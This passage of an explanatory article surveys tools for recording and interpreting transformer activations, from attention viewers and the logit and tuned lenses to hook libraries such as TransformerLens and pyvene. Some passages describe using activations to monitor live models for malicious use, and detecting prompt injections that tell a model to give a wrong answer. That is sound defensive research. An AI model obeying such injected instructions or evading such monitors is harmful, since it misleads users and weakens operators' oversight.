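# Tools for debugging and monitoring what happens inside transformer models, token by token

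## What a transformer computes for each token, and what can be recorded

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one small piece at a time. Most are transformers, a design that Google researchers introduced in 2017. To predict each piece, a transformer computes large intermediate arrays of numbers, called *activations*, layer by layer, and then overwrites most of them. The software that runs a model normally logs only the input and output text, not the activations.

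Since 2017, researchers and engineers have built tools to record activations, make them readable, and change them while the model runs. Some tools visualize which words a model drew on. Others translate an activation into a ranked list of vocabulary words, trace a prediction back to the components that produced it, or train a small classifier to detect one property of the text being processed. Developers mostly use these tools to find faults. A newer use is monitoring a running model for dangerous behaviour. The tools all access the same few points in the computation, and interpreting their output requires knowing the path a token takes through the model.

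### From text to logits

When a transformer is given the prompt "The museum in Oslo opens at nine, so we flew to", a program called a tokeniser first cuts the text into *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. The model uses that number to look up the token's row in the embedding matrix, a table with one learned vector (a list of numbers) for every token in the vocabulary. At this point, the vector for the last token, "to", holds little more than the token's identity.

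Models that generate text are mostly decoder-only transformers, in which each position can draw on itself and earlier positions but never on later ones. Every position has a running vector, and every layer adds something to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the *residual stream*. They describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing itself, and the layers pass information to one another through it. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. In simplified form, one layer updates it like this:

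h(l+1) = h(l) + a(l) + m(l)

Here l is the layer number, and h(l) is the residual-stream vector at one token position as it enters that layer. The starting value h(0) is the embedding. The term a(l) is the summed output of the layer's attention heads at that position, and m(l) is the output of its MLP block, which takes h(l) + a(l) as input. The formula leaves out layer normalisation, which rescales the vector before each block in modern models, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*.

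An *attention head* copies information from earlier token positions to the current one. It multiplies the residual vector at each position by three learned matrices, which gives a query, a key and a value for that position. It then compares the current position's query with the keys:

w(i, j) = softmax over j ≤ i of [ q(i) · k(j) / √d ]

In this formula, i is the current position, j runs over every position up to and including i, q and k are the query and key vectors, and d is their length, often 64 or 128. The softmax function turns the scores into attention weights, which are positive and sum to one. The head multiplies each value vector by its attention weight and adds up the results. It then multiplies the sum by a fourth learned matrix and adds the result to the residual stream at position i.

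In the museum sentence, a head at "to" could give most of its weight to "Oslo" and so bring information about the city to the position where the model can use it. Elhage and colleagues stress that this operation has two separable parts. Queries and keys determine where the information comes from, while the value and output matrices determine what gets copied. A large attention weight on "Oslo" therefore identifies the source, but not whether the head copied the city's name, its country or only the fact that a place name occurred there.

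The *MLP block* (for multilayer perceptron, also called the feed-forward network) works on each position separately. It multiplies the residual vector by one matrix, applies a non-linear function to each resulting number to get the neuron activations, and multiplies these by a second matrix to return to the size of the residual stream. There are typically four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Ferrando and colleagues describe the first matrix as a set of pattern detectors: the better a pattern matches, the more of a fixed vector the block adds to the stream. Many recent models split this block into "experts" and use only a few for each token. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of open Chinese models, reports that the larger model has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for any one token. In such models, the choice of experts for each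 token is also worth recording.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual vector at the final position by the *unembedding* matrix, which gives one raw score, or *logit*, for every token in the vocabulary. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities, and the software draws the next token from them, subject to settings such as temperature, which flattens or sharpens the distribution. If it draws "Oslo", it adds that token to the text, and the model then runs the new token through the layers.

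Because the residual stream is a sum and the unembedding is a matrix multiplication, the logits are also a sum. Ferrando and colleagues write them as separate contributions from the embedding, each head and each MLP block. If the last normalisation step is held constant, a developer can calculate how much of the score for "Oslo" came directly from a given head. A head can also affect the score by changing what later layers compute, but this calculation includes that effect in the later layers' contributions.

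Not every current model follows the simple update. DeepSeek-V4 widens the residual stream into several parallel vectors for each position and mixes them at every layer, with the rule

X(l+1) = B·X(l) + C·F(A·X(l))

where X(l) is the stack of parallel vectors and F is the layer's own computation. The matrix A combines the vectors into one input for the layer, C spreads the output back over them, and B mixes the old vectors with each other. Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Ablate and Rescue*, point out that most interpretability techniques assume a single stream and do not transfer directly. They trained a model of this type with 781 million parameters and four streams, set two streams at a time to zero, and then restored one of the pair. With streams 0 and 1 zeroed, restoring stream 0 undid on average 84% of the damage to the model's predictions, and restoring stream 1 undid 59%. A tool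 that reads only one stream of such a model may therefore get an incomplete picture, and how incomplete depends on which stream it reads.

### Prefill, decode and the key-value cache

During *prefill*, the model processes all the prompt tokens in parallel, in one pass, and produces the first output token. During *decode*, it produces the rest one at a time, with a full pass through the layers for each, so the activations for the answer become available token by token. All the activations for the prompt exist before the user sees any of the answer, so a monitor that reads them can in principle judge a request before the model replies.

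Reprocessing the whole text for each new token would make decoding very slow, so servers store the keys and values of earlier tokens in a *key-value cache*. These stay the same as the text grows because a position never depends on later ones. At each step, the model computes a query, key and value for the newest token only, appends the key and value to the cache, and compares the query with all the cached keys. *Benchmarking KV-Cache Optimizations across Task Quality and System Performance for Long-Context Serving* (Agrawal and Mayer, 2026) reports that caching reduces the attention work at each step from the order of N² operations to the order of N, for a text of N tokens.

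The price is memory. *RAPID-Serve* (2026) gives the size of the cache in bytes as

2 × L × S × H × D × E

for L layers, S tokens, H heads that store keys and values, D numbers per head and E bytes per number; the factor of two covers keys and values. Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, each with eight such heads of 128 numbers. At two bytes per number the cache takes 131,072 bytes per token, or about 13 gigabytes for a text of 100,000 tokens.

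The cache is the only part of a token's activations that servers routinely keep after processing the token, but it is hard to use as a faithful record. It contains no residual vectors, attention weights or MLP activations. Some servers also shrink it by rounding the stored numbers or deleting the tokens that seem least important, and Agrawal and Mayer note that deleted tokens cannot be recovered. DeepSeek-V4 merges the entries of neighbouring tokens by design, so a cached entry no longer corresponds to a single token.

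Caching also leaves gaps in what a tool can record. Many requests to a server begin with the same text, such as a long set of standing instructions. With prefix caching, which *Accelerating Cross-Model LLM Inference via Attention Map Reuse* (2026) describes, the server computes the keys and values for that text once and reuses them for later requests. In long sessions with an AI agent, the model likewise processes only the newly added tokens in each round, according to *Efficient Agentic LLM Serving over SSD-based Sparse KV Storage* (2026). A tool that copies activations as they are computed therefore records nothing for the reused positions. A complete record requires turning off reuse or keeping the activations from the first pass.

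### What each recording is good for

The table lists the main recordable quantities in the order in which the model computes them.

| Quantity | How many | A question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Token numbers | One per position | Did the model receive the text that the developer meant to send? |
| Residual-stream vectors | One per position and layer | What information is present at this position after this many layers? |
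| Queries and keys | One of each per position and head (some heads share keys) | Why did a head favour one earlier position over another? |
| Attention weights | One per head for every pair of positions | Which earlier tokens did a head draw on? |
| Values and head outputs | One of each per position and head (some heads share values) | What did a head copy, and which logits did it raise? |
| MLP activations | One per neuron, position and layer | Which learned patterns matched here? |
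| Logits | One per vocabulary token at each step | Which other tokens came close, and by how much did they lose? |

Residual vectors are the most general of these. As *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) explains, heads and MLP blocks can pass information from one layer or position to another only through these vectors. Anyone with the model's weights and the residual vectors for every position can therefore recompute the rest of the table afterwards, apart from small rounding differences.

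Residual vectors are also hard to interpret. Elhage and colleagues observe that one could rotate the whole residual stream, and every matrix that touches it, without changing the model's behaviour. There is therefore no reason to expect the 1,702nd number in a residual vector to mean anything by itself, and tools have to look for meaningful *directions*, each of them a combination of many numbers. Single neurons inside an MLP block are more likely to correspond to something recognisable, because the non-linear function acts on each one separately, but this isn't guaranteed.

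Attention weights, though easy to draw, are hard to obtain from a production server. Their number grows with the square of the text's length. For Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads, a prompt of 10,000 tokens yields about 50 billion of them. Fast servers therefore use fused attention routines, which calculate a head's output in small blocks and never hold the full set of weights in memory. *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) marks attention weights as inaccessible in its table of recording points, unless a developer modifies those routines. Queries, keys, values, residual vectors, MLP activations and logits were all accessible.

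### Metrics, logs and activations

Operators of language models already collect a great deal of data, most of it about the machinery or the text.

*System metrics* describe the health of the service. vLLM is a widely used *serving engine*, software that runs a model for many users at once. Its documentation page *Production Metrics* lists queue lengths, the time to the first token, the time spent in prefill and in decode, and how full the key-value cache is. An operator can use these metrics to see that answers are slow and often why. The only metric on the list that gives information about what the model computed is a counter of requests whose logits contained a NaN ("not a number", the result of an invalid calculation such as zero divided by zero).

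*Application logs* record prompts, outputs, calls to outside tools and the results of those calls. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for monitoring data, defines a common set of fields for these logs. Its *Gen AI* registry has fields for messages, tool arguments, retrieved documents, token counts, sampling settings and evaluation scores, but none for activations, attention weights or logits. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* make recording prompts and outputs opt-in, with a warning that they are likely to contain personal data.

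*Activation records* are copies of the quantities in the table above, and they can hold information that never appears in the text. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper from Anthropic, describes a case in which the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 was processing suspicious search results. A reading of the model's middle layers showed the concept of a prompt injection, which is text planted to override a model's instructions. An application log would have contained the search results and the reply, but not this intermediate assessment.

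Ordinary LLM observability products record application logs and some metrics, but not activations. *AI Trust OS* (2026) lists what platforms such as LangSmith, Datadog LLM Observability, Weights and Biases and Arize AI capture: traces of each call, evaluation results, token use, latency and, in some configurations, the inputs and outputs. One reason activations are left out is that a company using a closed model over the internet gets back text, not activations, so its logging product cannot record them. Another reason is size, since the residual vectors of Llama-3.1-8B take about 260 kilobytes per token, compared with about four bytes for the token's text.

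People who run a model themselves have more options, though Yu and colleagues call the existing ones sparse. Hugging Face's software, a common way to run open models, can return logits, attention weights and residual vectors on request. Serving engines offer limited plug-ins or debugging modes. Developers can also attach their own recording code, called forward hooks, to a model's components, but this slows a busy server considerably.

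Few operators could combine these kinds of record even if they had them all. Sisodia (2026), in *AI Observability for Large Language Model Systems*, sorts monitoring into five layers, from model internals down to the timing of individual GPU operations, and finds no existing system that connects signals across them. For example, a model's confidence in an answer may be low because the question is hard, or because the server ran short of memory and evicted part of the key-value cache. The evidence for these two explanations ends up in separate tools.

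### Debugging and safety oversight

*Debugging* means finding the cause of a fault someone has already noticed. Suppose vLLM's counter of NaN logits starts to rise after a software update. A developer can rerun a failing request, record the residual stream after every layer, and look for the first layer where a NaN appears, which probably contains the faulty component.

*Safety oversight* means detecting dangerous behaviour that nobody has yet noticed, reliably enough to act on. Yu and colleagues give the example of an operator who continuously extracts activations from live conversations to spot malicious use and stop the model before it finishes its answer.

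Debugging and monitoring may require different things from the same tool. A developer who is debugging can check a misleading reading against the known fault and move on. An operator who is monitoring has no known fault to check against, so they must know in advance how often the tool misses real danger and how often it raises a false alarm.

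## Attention maps and layer-by-layer predictions, 2017–2023

The first tools for looking inside transformers drew attention weights, because these are the easiest activations to display. In 2017 Llion Jones, one of the transformer's inventors, wrote a viewer that drew the weights as lines between words. *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* (Vig, 2019) presented BertViz, an open-source tool that extended Jones's design to OpenAI's decoder-only GPT-2 and Google's BERT. BERT reads a whole passage at once, so each position can draw on later positions as well as earlier ones. It was trained to fill in hidden words rather than to continue a text.

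### What attention viewers show

The head view of BertViz shows a text in two columns and draws lines from each token on the left to the tokens it attends to on the right. Colour identifies the head, and a thicker line means a larger weight. The model view arranges thumbnails of these drawings in a grid of layers and heads so that users can skim them. BERT-Large, for example, has 24 layers of 16 heads and produces 384 maps for every input. The neuron view shows each value in the query and key vectors, so a user can find the entries that produce a large weight.

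Vig used the viewer to sort heads by what they seemed to do. One head in GPT-2 put its weight on the previous word, another spread it evenly over the earlier words, and others focused on list items, verbs or acronyms. Vig also looked for the source of a gender bias. After a prompt in which the doctor asked the nurse a question, GPT-2 treated "She" at the start of the next sentence as the nurse and "He" as the doctor. One head showed a matching pattern, with "She" attending strongly to "nurse" and "He" attending more to "doctor". This gave developers a specific head to investigate, but BertViz could not switch it off to check whether the bias went away.

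*What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) measured how well individual attention heads track grammar. For each of the 144 heads in BERT's base version, the paper took the other word with the largest weight as the head's prediction for a given word. On newspaper sentences with grammatical annotations, one head gave the most weight to the right noun for 94.3% of determiners (words like "the"), and another gave the most weight to the right verb for 86.8% of direct objects. Always choosing the word at the best fixed distance would have scored 51.7% and 40.0%. No single head did well across all types of grammatical link. The best one found 34.5% of all links, against 26.3% for always choosing the next word. *A Primer in BERTology* (2020), a survey, cites evidence that most heads encode no non-trivial linguistic information, at least after further training on a standard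 set of language tasks.

Hoover, Strobelt and Gehrmann (2019), in *exBERT*, warned that attention alone can lead to faulty interpretations, and they built a viewer that also takes the vector at a chosen token and finds the 50 most similar token vectors in an annotated book. They used *The Wizard of Oz*. In one example, they hid the word "escape" in "The girl ran to a local pub to escape the din of her city" and searched at each layer. In the early layers, the nearest matches were mostly punctuation and determiners. The matches did not clearly indicate a verb until layer 6, and BERT's final predictions included "pass", "hear" and "breathe". The search also turned up a pattern that a head-by-head viewer would have missed. At layer 5, two heads together tracked direct objects, with some errors, although no single head did.

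*AttentionViz* (2023), a later attention viewer, plots queries and keys in one shared space, so users can compare a head's behaviour across many inputs instead of one sentence at a time.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether the thickest lines in an attention map lead to the words that produced a model's answer. They trained models to classify film reviews, news articles and hospital notes, to answer questions, and to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In most of these models, none of which were transformers, a recurrent network read the text in both directions and produced one vector per word, and a single attention layer then averaged the vectors.

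Jain and Wallace argued that if attention weights explain predictions, they should agree with other measures of how much each word matters. They compared the weights with the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes as a word's input changes, and with leave-one-out, which measures how much the output changes when they delete the word. They scored agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Between attention and gradients, the average τ was about 0.37 for film reviews and only about 0.1 for telling hockey posts from baseball posts. In most tasks, gradients and leave-one-out agreed much better with each other than with attention.

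When Jain and Wallace replaced the recurrent network with a simple layer that processed each word separately, τ rose to about 0.65 on both tasks. They suspected that the recurrent network was mixing information from neighbouring words into each word's vector before the attention layer, so a large weight on the vector for "waste" was also a weight on its neighbours. The same concern applies to transformers, where every layer after the first attends to vectors that earlier layers have mixed.

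They also tested whether different weights would change the prediction. They shuffled the weights for each text 100 times and found many cases where the output barely changed, even when the original map had focused on a few words. Then they searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that changed a classifier's output by no more than 0.01. For one negative film review, the original map highlighted "waste" and the replacement highlighted "was", but both gave the same strongly negative score. Changing the weights did change the prediction in some cases, such as when a hospital note indicated diabetes, usually through a few telling words.

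Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted Jain and Wallace's comparison of attention weights with other measures but not their search for alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the network that computes them and chosen new ones separately for each text. An average film review in their data has 179 tokens and the output is a single number, so many weightings can be expected to give the same result. They had not shown that any trained model would produce those weightings.

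Wiegreffe and Pinter first tested whether the tasks needed attention. They forced a model to weight every word equally and compared F1 scores, which account for both missed cases and false alarms (1 is perfect). On the task of telling world news from business news, the score fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. They concluded that "Attention is not explanation if you don't need it" and dropped both news tasks. They also retrained the same model from eight random starting points. On hospital notes from patients without diabetes, the weights varied widely between runs, so Jain and Wallace's alternative weights were less remarkable there than they had seemed. This variation is still a problem for developers, because retraining a model could change which words appear to explain its predictions.

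They then trained a complete second model, the adversary, to make the same predictions with attention as different as possible. It succeeded, though the differences in attention were smaller than those found with Jain and Wallace's method. On film reviews, one adversary scored 0.906, about the same as the original model. Its attention weights diverged from the original's by 0.405, out of a maximum of about 0.69.

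Finally, they checked whether the weights helped a simpler model that looked at each word in isolation. The table gives the simpler model's F1 scores with weights from different sources.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes notes | Anaemia notes | Film-review sentences | Full film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for every word | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
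| Original attention model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights outperformed the simpler model's own weights on all four tasks, so they contain information about which words matter. The adversary's weights did much worse on three of the four tasks.

The two papers disagree more about what an explanation is than about the results. Wiegreffe and Pinter distinguish a *plausible* explanation, which makes sense to a person, from a *faithful* one, which describes how the model actually reached its answer. They defend attention as a source of plausible explanations, but say their own adversarial models should make anyone looking for the one faithful explanation cautious. A plausible explanation can help a developer decide what to test next when hunting a bug, but they need a faithful one to know that a word caused the error. *The elephant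 in the interpretability room* (2020) argues that anyone who wants faithful scores for input words should use methods designed for that purpose, such as gradients, instead of attention. The survey *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) judged that the debate was unlikely to end soon.

### Attention sinks

Attention maps of transformers often show strong attention to a token that carries little information. Clark and colleagues found that over half of the attention in layers 6 to 10 of BERT went to the separator token, which marks the end of a passage. An even spread would have given it about 1/64. They suspected that heads use the separator as a "no-op", a way of doing nothing. For instance, in the head that links direct objects to verbs, words that weren't nouns mostly attended to the separator. From layer 5 on, small changes in attention to the separator had very little effect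 on BERT's output.

Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, named the phenomenon the *attention sink* and showed that in decoder-only models it occurs at the start of the text. They attribute it to the softmax, which makes a head's weights sum to one even when the head has nothing relevant to copy. The spare weight goes to the first tokens because every later position can attend to them. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) cites a measurement on a 15-billion-parameter model in which the first token received 46.7% of all attention, and 83% in one layer.

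While trying to save memory, Xiao and colleagues discovered how much models depend on the attention sink. They ran Meta's Llama-2-13B on a book, keeping only the keys and values of the latest 1,024 tokens. Its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely candidates for the next token, rose to 5,158. When they kept the first four tokens and the latest 1,020, perplexity was 5.40. Replacing those first four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so their position mattered far more than their content.

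This is compatible with Clark and colleagues' finding that attention to the separator hardly mattered, because they measured the effect of small changes in a different model, whereas Xiao and colleagues removed the sink altogether. If a head puts 90% of its weight on the first token, deleting that token makes every other weight ten times larger. A head that had added almost nothing to the residual stream then adds a large, irrelevant vector.

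Researchers still disagree about what sinks are for. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, argue that sinks keep the model from mixing information between tokens too much. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) points out that the first token in a decoder-only model never receives information from any other token, which makes it a stable anchor. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, traced the sink to a circuit in two transformer blocks that works whatever the first token means. By contrast, *BOS Summary* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, cites recent work arguing that the sink holds global information that shapes the output.

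An attention map can still mislead after the sink is hidden. Suppose a head gives 95% of its weight to the first token, 3% to "Oslo" and 2% to everything else. Hiding the first token and rescaling the rest raises "Oslo" to 60%, even though the head copied very little from it. A better approach is to multiply each weight by the length of the vector it scales. According to *A Primer in BERTology*, this reduces the apparent attention to special tokens, though many important heads remain hard to interpret.

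### The logit lens

Attention maps show where information comes from but not what the model does with it. In 2020 a pseudonymous blogger, nostalgebraist, proposed in *interpreting GPT* a way to see the prediction itself take shape. The *logit lens* applies the unembedding matrix after every layer instead of only the last:

p(l) = softmax(W_U · norm(h(l)))

Here h(l) is the residual-stream vector after layer l, norm is the model's final normalisation step, and W_U is the unembedding matrix. p(l) gives the probability each token in the vocabulary would have if the model stopped at layer l.

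A model with two-number vectors, a three-token vocabulary and no normalisation illustrates this. The rows of its unembedding matrix are (1, 0) for "Paris", (0, 1) for "London" and (0.5, 0.5) for "the". After layer 1, the residual vector is (0.2, 1.0). Layer 2 adds (2.0, −0.5), which gives (2.2, 0.5). The lens computes each token's logit by multiplying the residual vector by that token's row, entry by entry, and adding the products.

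| | Paris | London | the |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit after layer 1 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Probability after layer 1 | 21% | 47% | 32% |
| Logit after layer 2 | 2.2 | 0.5 | 1.35 |
| Probability after layer 2 | 62% | 11% | 27% |

The leading token changes from "London" to "Paris" at layer 2. If "Paris" is wrong, the developer can start at layer 2 and split that layer's update into the contributions of attention and the MLP block. If "Paris" is right but the model still predicts "London" for another prompt, the developer can compare what layer 2 adds for each prompt.

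However, the layer where the answer changes may not be the one that contributed most. After layer 1, "Paris" trails "London" by 0.8. If each of the next three layers had closed that gap by 0.3, the lead would have changed at layer 4, although layers 2 and 3 contributed just as much. The gap between the two logits is therefore worth plotting as well as the top token.

nostalgebraist tried the lens on the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers. The earliest layers sometimes gave nonsense, the next ones gave words of roughly the right kind, and later ones refined the guess. In the phrase "model with 175", from a description of GPT-3, the leading guess was "million" for a while and ended as a comma. The actual next word was "billion". A second test repeated the phrase "when people say plasma" with the last word missing. The model correctly predicted "plasma", but the word reached the top only in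 the last few layers, even though the model could have copied it from earlier in the prompt.

The middle layers don't have to use the same directions as the last one, so it isn't obvious that this should work. nostalgebraist suggested two reasons why it does. First, each layer adds to the residual stream instead of replacing it, so directions tend to keep their meaning. Second, weight decay, a common training method, penalises large weights, which favours spreading a change over many small steps.

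### LM-Debugger

The logit lens shows that a prediction changed at some layer, but not which part of the layer changed it. *LM-Debugger* (2022), an interactive tool for GPT-2 models, answers this for the MLP blocks. It splits each block's output into one term per neuron,

m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … + mₙvₙ

where each m is a neuron's activation and each v is the fixed vector that it scales. The tool multiplies each v by the unembedding matrix and lists the tokens whose scores it raises most. A developer can then read an MLP update as a list of promoted words. For each layer, LM-Debugger shows the leading predictions before and after the MLP block, together with the ten largest terms of the sum.

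The tool's creators traced the prompt "This book is for" through a 24-layer GPT-2. At layer 10 the leading continuations included "sale" and "example", which fit if "for" introduces a purpose. At layer 15 they included "sale", "anyone" and "ages", and by layer 20 the list began with "beginners", "anyone" and "adults". The large MLP terms changed similarly, from promoting words like "instance" to promoting words like "readers" and "people".

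Users can also switch a term off by setting m to zero, or on by setting m to the largest value in that layer. For the prompt "My wife is working as a", GPT-2's top predictions were "nurse", "teacher" and "waitress". The creators searched for vectors that promote words such as "software" and "engineer", found two, about 0.002% of the total, and switched them on. The top predictions became "software", "programmer", "consultant" and "developer".

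This is stronger evidence than a map because it comes from changing the model and observing the result. But it shows only that the two vectors *can* produce software jobs, not why GPT-2 had predicted "nurse". To find out why, a developer would have to switch off the terms that promote "nurse" and see whether the prediction changes. Even then they could miss the cause, because LM-Debugger doesn't break down the output of attention heads. In the worked example, if a head had written the (2.0, −0.5), the tool would have shown "Paris" already in the lead before the MLP block, but not how it got there.

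### Why early layers read badly, and the tuned lens

The logit lens worked well on GPT-2 but poorly on several later models. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found that the logit lens gave no interpretable predictions for GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. For BLOOM and the smallest OPT model, its top prediction was often the input token in more than half of the layers.

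"Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens" (2023) offers two main explanations for why the logit lens, which applies the unembedding matrix to intermediate layers, can misread early ones. First, stopping at layer l amounts to assuming that all later layers add nothing. If those layers always add roughly the same vector, whatever the text, the model comes to rely on that addition, and an early reading will lack it. Second, the further apart two layers are, the less alike the patterns in their vectors, and the last layer often differs sharply from the ones before it. The unembedding matrix fits the last layer, so it can misread a vector from layer 3. A few numbers in the vector can also be far larger than the rest in some layers and distort the reading.

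The *tuned lens* corrects for both problems by training a small translator for each layer:

p(l) = softmax(W_U · norm(A(l)·h(l) + b(l)))

The vector b(l) stands in for what later layers usually add, and the matrix A(l) converts the layer's directions into those of the last layer. Belrose and colleagues leave the model unchanged and train A(l) and b(l) to make p(l) as close as possible to the model's final prediction. Training a full set of translators takes less than an hour on eight GPUs. Belrose and colleagues also found that translators trained on a base model work well on fine-tuned versions of it.

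Averaged over many texts, the logit lens gives some tokens a far higher probability than the model does. The tuned lens has much less of this bias. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens's bias was about 4 to 5 bits in most layers. The same measure gave 0.0068 bits between the outputs of two Pythia models, one of them about 75 times the size of the other.

It also let the team examine failures that the logit lens had missed. They gave BLOOM and two GPT-Neo models prompts with wrong example answers. Accuracy peaked at an early layer and fell to chance by the last one. A developer who saw only the output might conclude that the model couldn't do the task, even though later layers had overridden a better answer.

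Because the lens is trained to match the model's final prediction, a translator could learn to guess the answer from clues that the model itself never uses. To check for this, Belrose and colleagues found the directions that most affected the lens, erased them from the model's own activations, and measured how much the output changed. In layer 18 of a Pythia model, the directions that mattered most to the lens also mattered most to the model (rank correlation 0.89), and none mattered to the lens alone. This is good evidence that the lens relies on information the model uses, but it does not show whether a particular word the lens displays caused a particular answer. The later Jacobian lens, described in the section on putting activations into words, is another way of correcting early readings.

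Belrose and colleagues also tested whether the tuned lens could detect prompt injections. They took prompts from nine multiple-choice tasks, added an instruction to print a wrong answer, and looked for unusual changes in the predictions from layer to layer. This separated altered prompts from normal ones almost perfectly on five tasks. A simpler method, which measured how unusual the raw vector in the middle layer was without translating it into words, did equally well on those five and better on two others.

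### Why a readable token need not be a cause

A lens shows which tokens an activation would favour if the model stopped at that layer, but later layers can use the activation in ways unrelated to those tokens.

Layer-by-layer predictions can mislead, as the worked example shows. "London" leads with 47% after layer 1, but it does not help to produce the final prediction, "Paris". If a developer deletes the part of the vector responsible for "London", changing (0.2, 1.0) to (0.2, 0), and layer 2 still adds (2.0, −0.5), the probability of "Paris" rises from 62% to 75%.

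The logit lens can also miss information that determines the answer. Suppose the vector had a third number, and every token's row in the unembedding matrix had a zero in that position. Layer 1 might use this number to record that the text is about France, and layer 2 might add the (2.0, −0.5) only when the number is large. The logit lens would still give exactly the same readings as before.

Brunello, Rigamonti and colleagues (2025), in *InTraVisTo*, ran into the same difficulty with a newer model and a more complete tool. InTraVisTo draws a grid with one column per token and one row per layer, and prints the decoded token in each cell. The team chose not to train translators, partly so that the tool would work on models that have none. Instead it decodes with a blend of the model's input and output embeddings:

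W(l) = (1 − l/L) · W_in + (l/L) · W_out

where L is the number of layers. Early layers are thus read mostly with the input embedding, which suits them better in models where the two matrices differ. A second diagram shows how much attention, the MLP blocks and the existing residual stream contribute at each layer, judged by the lengths of their vectors.

They used it to debug Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open model from the French company Mistral, which had failed to reverse the digits of 13843234. It wrote 43234381 instead of 43234831, swapping an 8 and a 3. At the position of the first wrong digit, the MLP block in the fourth layer from the end decoded as "8", the correct digit, but "3" remained the top prediction. The team suggested that the model had computed the right digit but failed to carry it through to the output. That block's share of the flow was 1.7%, compared with at least 1.8% for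 the other contributions at the same layer, a very small difference to support that explanation.

To test the idea, Brunello and colleagues replaced the "3" component of the vector with an "8" and let the model continue. It now wrote 432348313, with the two digits in the right order but an extra 3 at the end. They suspected that the inserted vector was unlike anything the model would have produced at that layer and had disturbed the tokens that followed. The test also can't identify the fault, because adding enough of "8" close to the output would produce an 8 whatever had gone wrong earlier. They describe causal analysis as still in progress.

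## Research libraries for recording and altering activations, 2021–2024

To find out whether an activation caused an answer, a developer has to change the activation and see whether the answer changes. In 2021 Anthropic's researchers already had an internal tool for this, Garcon, which attached their code to models running on a remote cluster. Outsiders had little comparable software. Neel Nanda, a former member of Anthropic's interpretability team, wrote TransformerLens because he found the open-source tools so frustrating, according to the library's README. Papers on two other libraries, pyvene and nnsight, followed in 2024. All three libraries work with PyTorch, the Python framework in which most open models run, and are more convenient than using PyTorch's hooks directly.

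### Forward hooks

A *forward hook* is a function that a developer attaches to one component of a model. PyTorch calls the function every time the component produces output, and the function can copy that output, change it, or both. In this simplified code, a hook saves the output of layer 6 and then sets the vector at the last position to zero:

```
saved = {}

def hook(component, input, output):
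    saved["layer 6"] = copy(output)   # record
    output[last_position] = 0         # overwrite
    return output                     # later layers use this version

handle = model.layers[6].attach(hook)
model.run("The museum in Oslo opens at nine, so we flew to")
handle.remove()
```

Small mistakes here can produce misleading results. Without the copy, the saved record would contain the zeros, because both names would refer to the same array. Without the last line, the hook would alter every later run. During text generation, the hook runs once for the whole prompt and then again for each new token, so this code would overwrite its record at every step and zero out every new token as well.

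Changing the activations of a few neurons can reverse what a model writes. In *NNsight and NDIF*, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) gave Llama-3.1-8B the prompt "The truth is the" and used a hook to set three neurons in one MLP block to 10. The model then produced "lie" instead of "truth".

### TransformerLens

Writing hooks by hand requires knowing what each component is called, and the names differ between model families. TransformerLens originally solved this by rebuilding every supported model in its own code with the same named *hook points*, so code written for one model works on others with few changes. A developer runs a prompt with one command and gets back the logits and a cache of activations. For example, the entry `blocks.0.attn.hook_pattern` holds the attention weights of the first layer. In the early documentation, *Transformer Lens*, Nanda said the aim was to get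 researchers from an idea to a result as quickly as possible.

Larson (2026) writes in *TransformerLens 3.0* that rebuilding every new architecture took significant effort and that any difference from the original model could cause bugs. The library covered only about two dozen model families when version 2.0 came out.

By default, TransformerLens also changed the weights as it loaded them, merging the normalisation parameters into neighbouring matrices and centring some of the weights. These changes make it easier to compare the contributions of different components, and they don't affect the model's predictions. But the recorded activations no longer match those of the original model, so a direction found in the rebuilt version may not work in the copy that a company runs.

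TransformerLens 3.0, released in April 2026, keeps the Hugging Face version of each model and wraps it in an adapter that gives the components standard names. It leaves the weights unchanged unless the developer asks for the old processing. A test suite compares each adapter's output with the original model's. According to the README, the library now covers more than 9,000 models in over 50 architecture families. At release, the maintainers were still working out how to load a model across several GPUs, according to the migration guide. Larson describes support for state-space models, an alternative to transformers, as a rough proof of concept.

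### pyvene

In pyvene, developers define an intervention with a configuration instead of code. They specify a layer, a component and an operation, such as replacing a vector, adding to it or only collecting it. pyvene then attaches "getter" hooks that save activations and "setter" hooks that overwrite them. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) chose this format so that researchers could upload an altered model to a public hub and others could rerun the same intervention.

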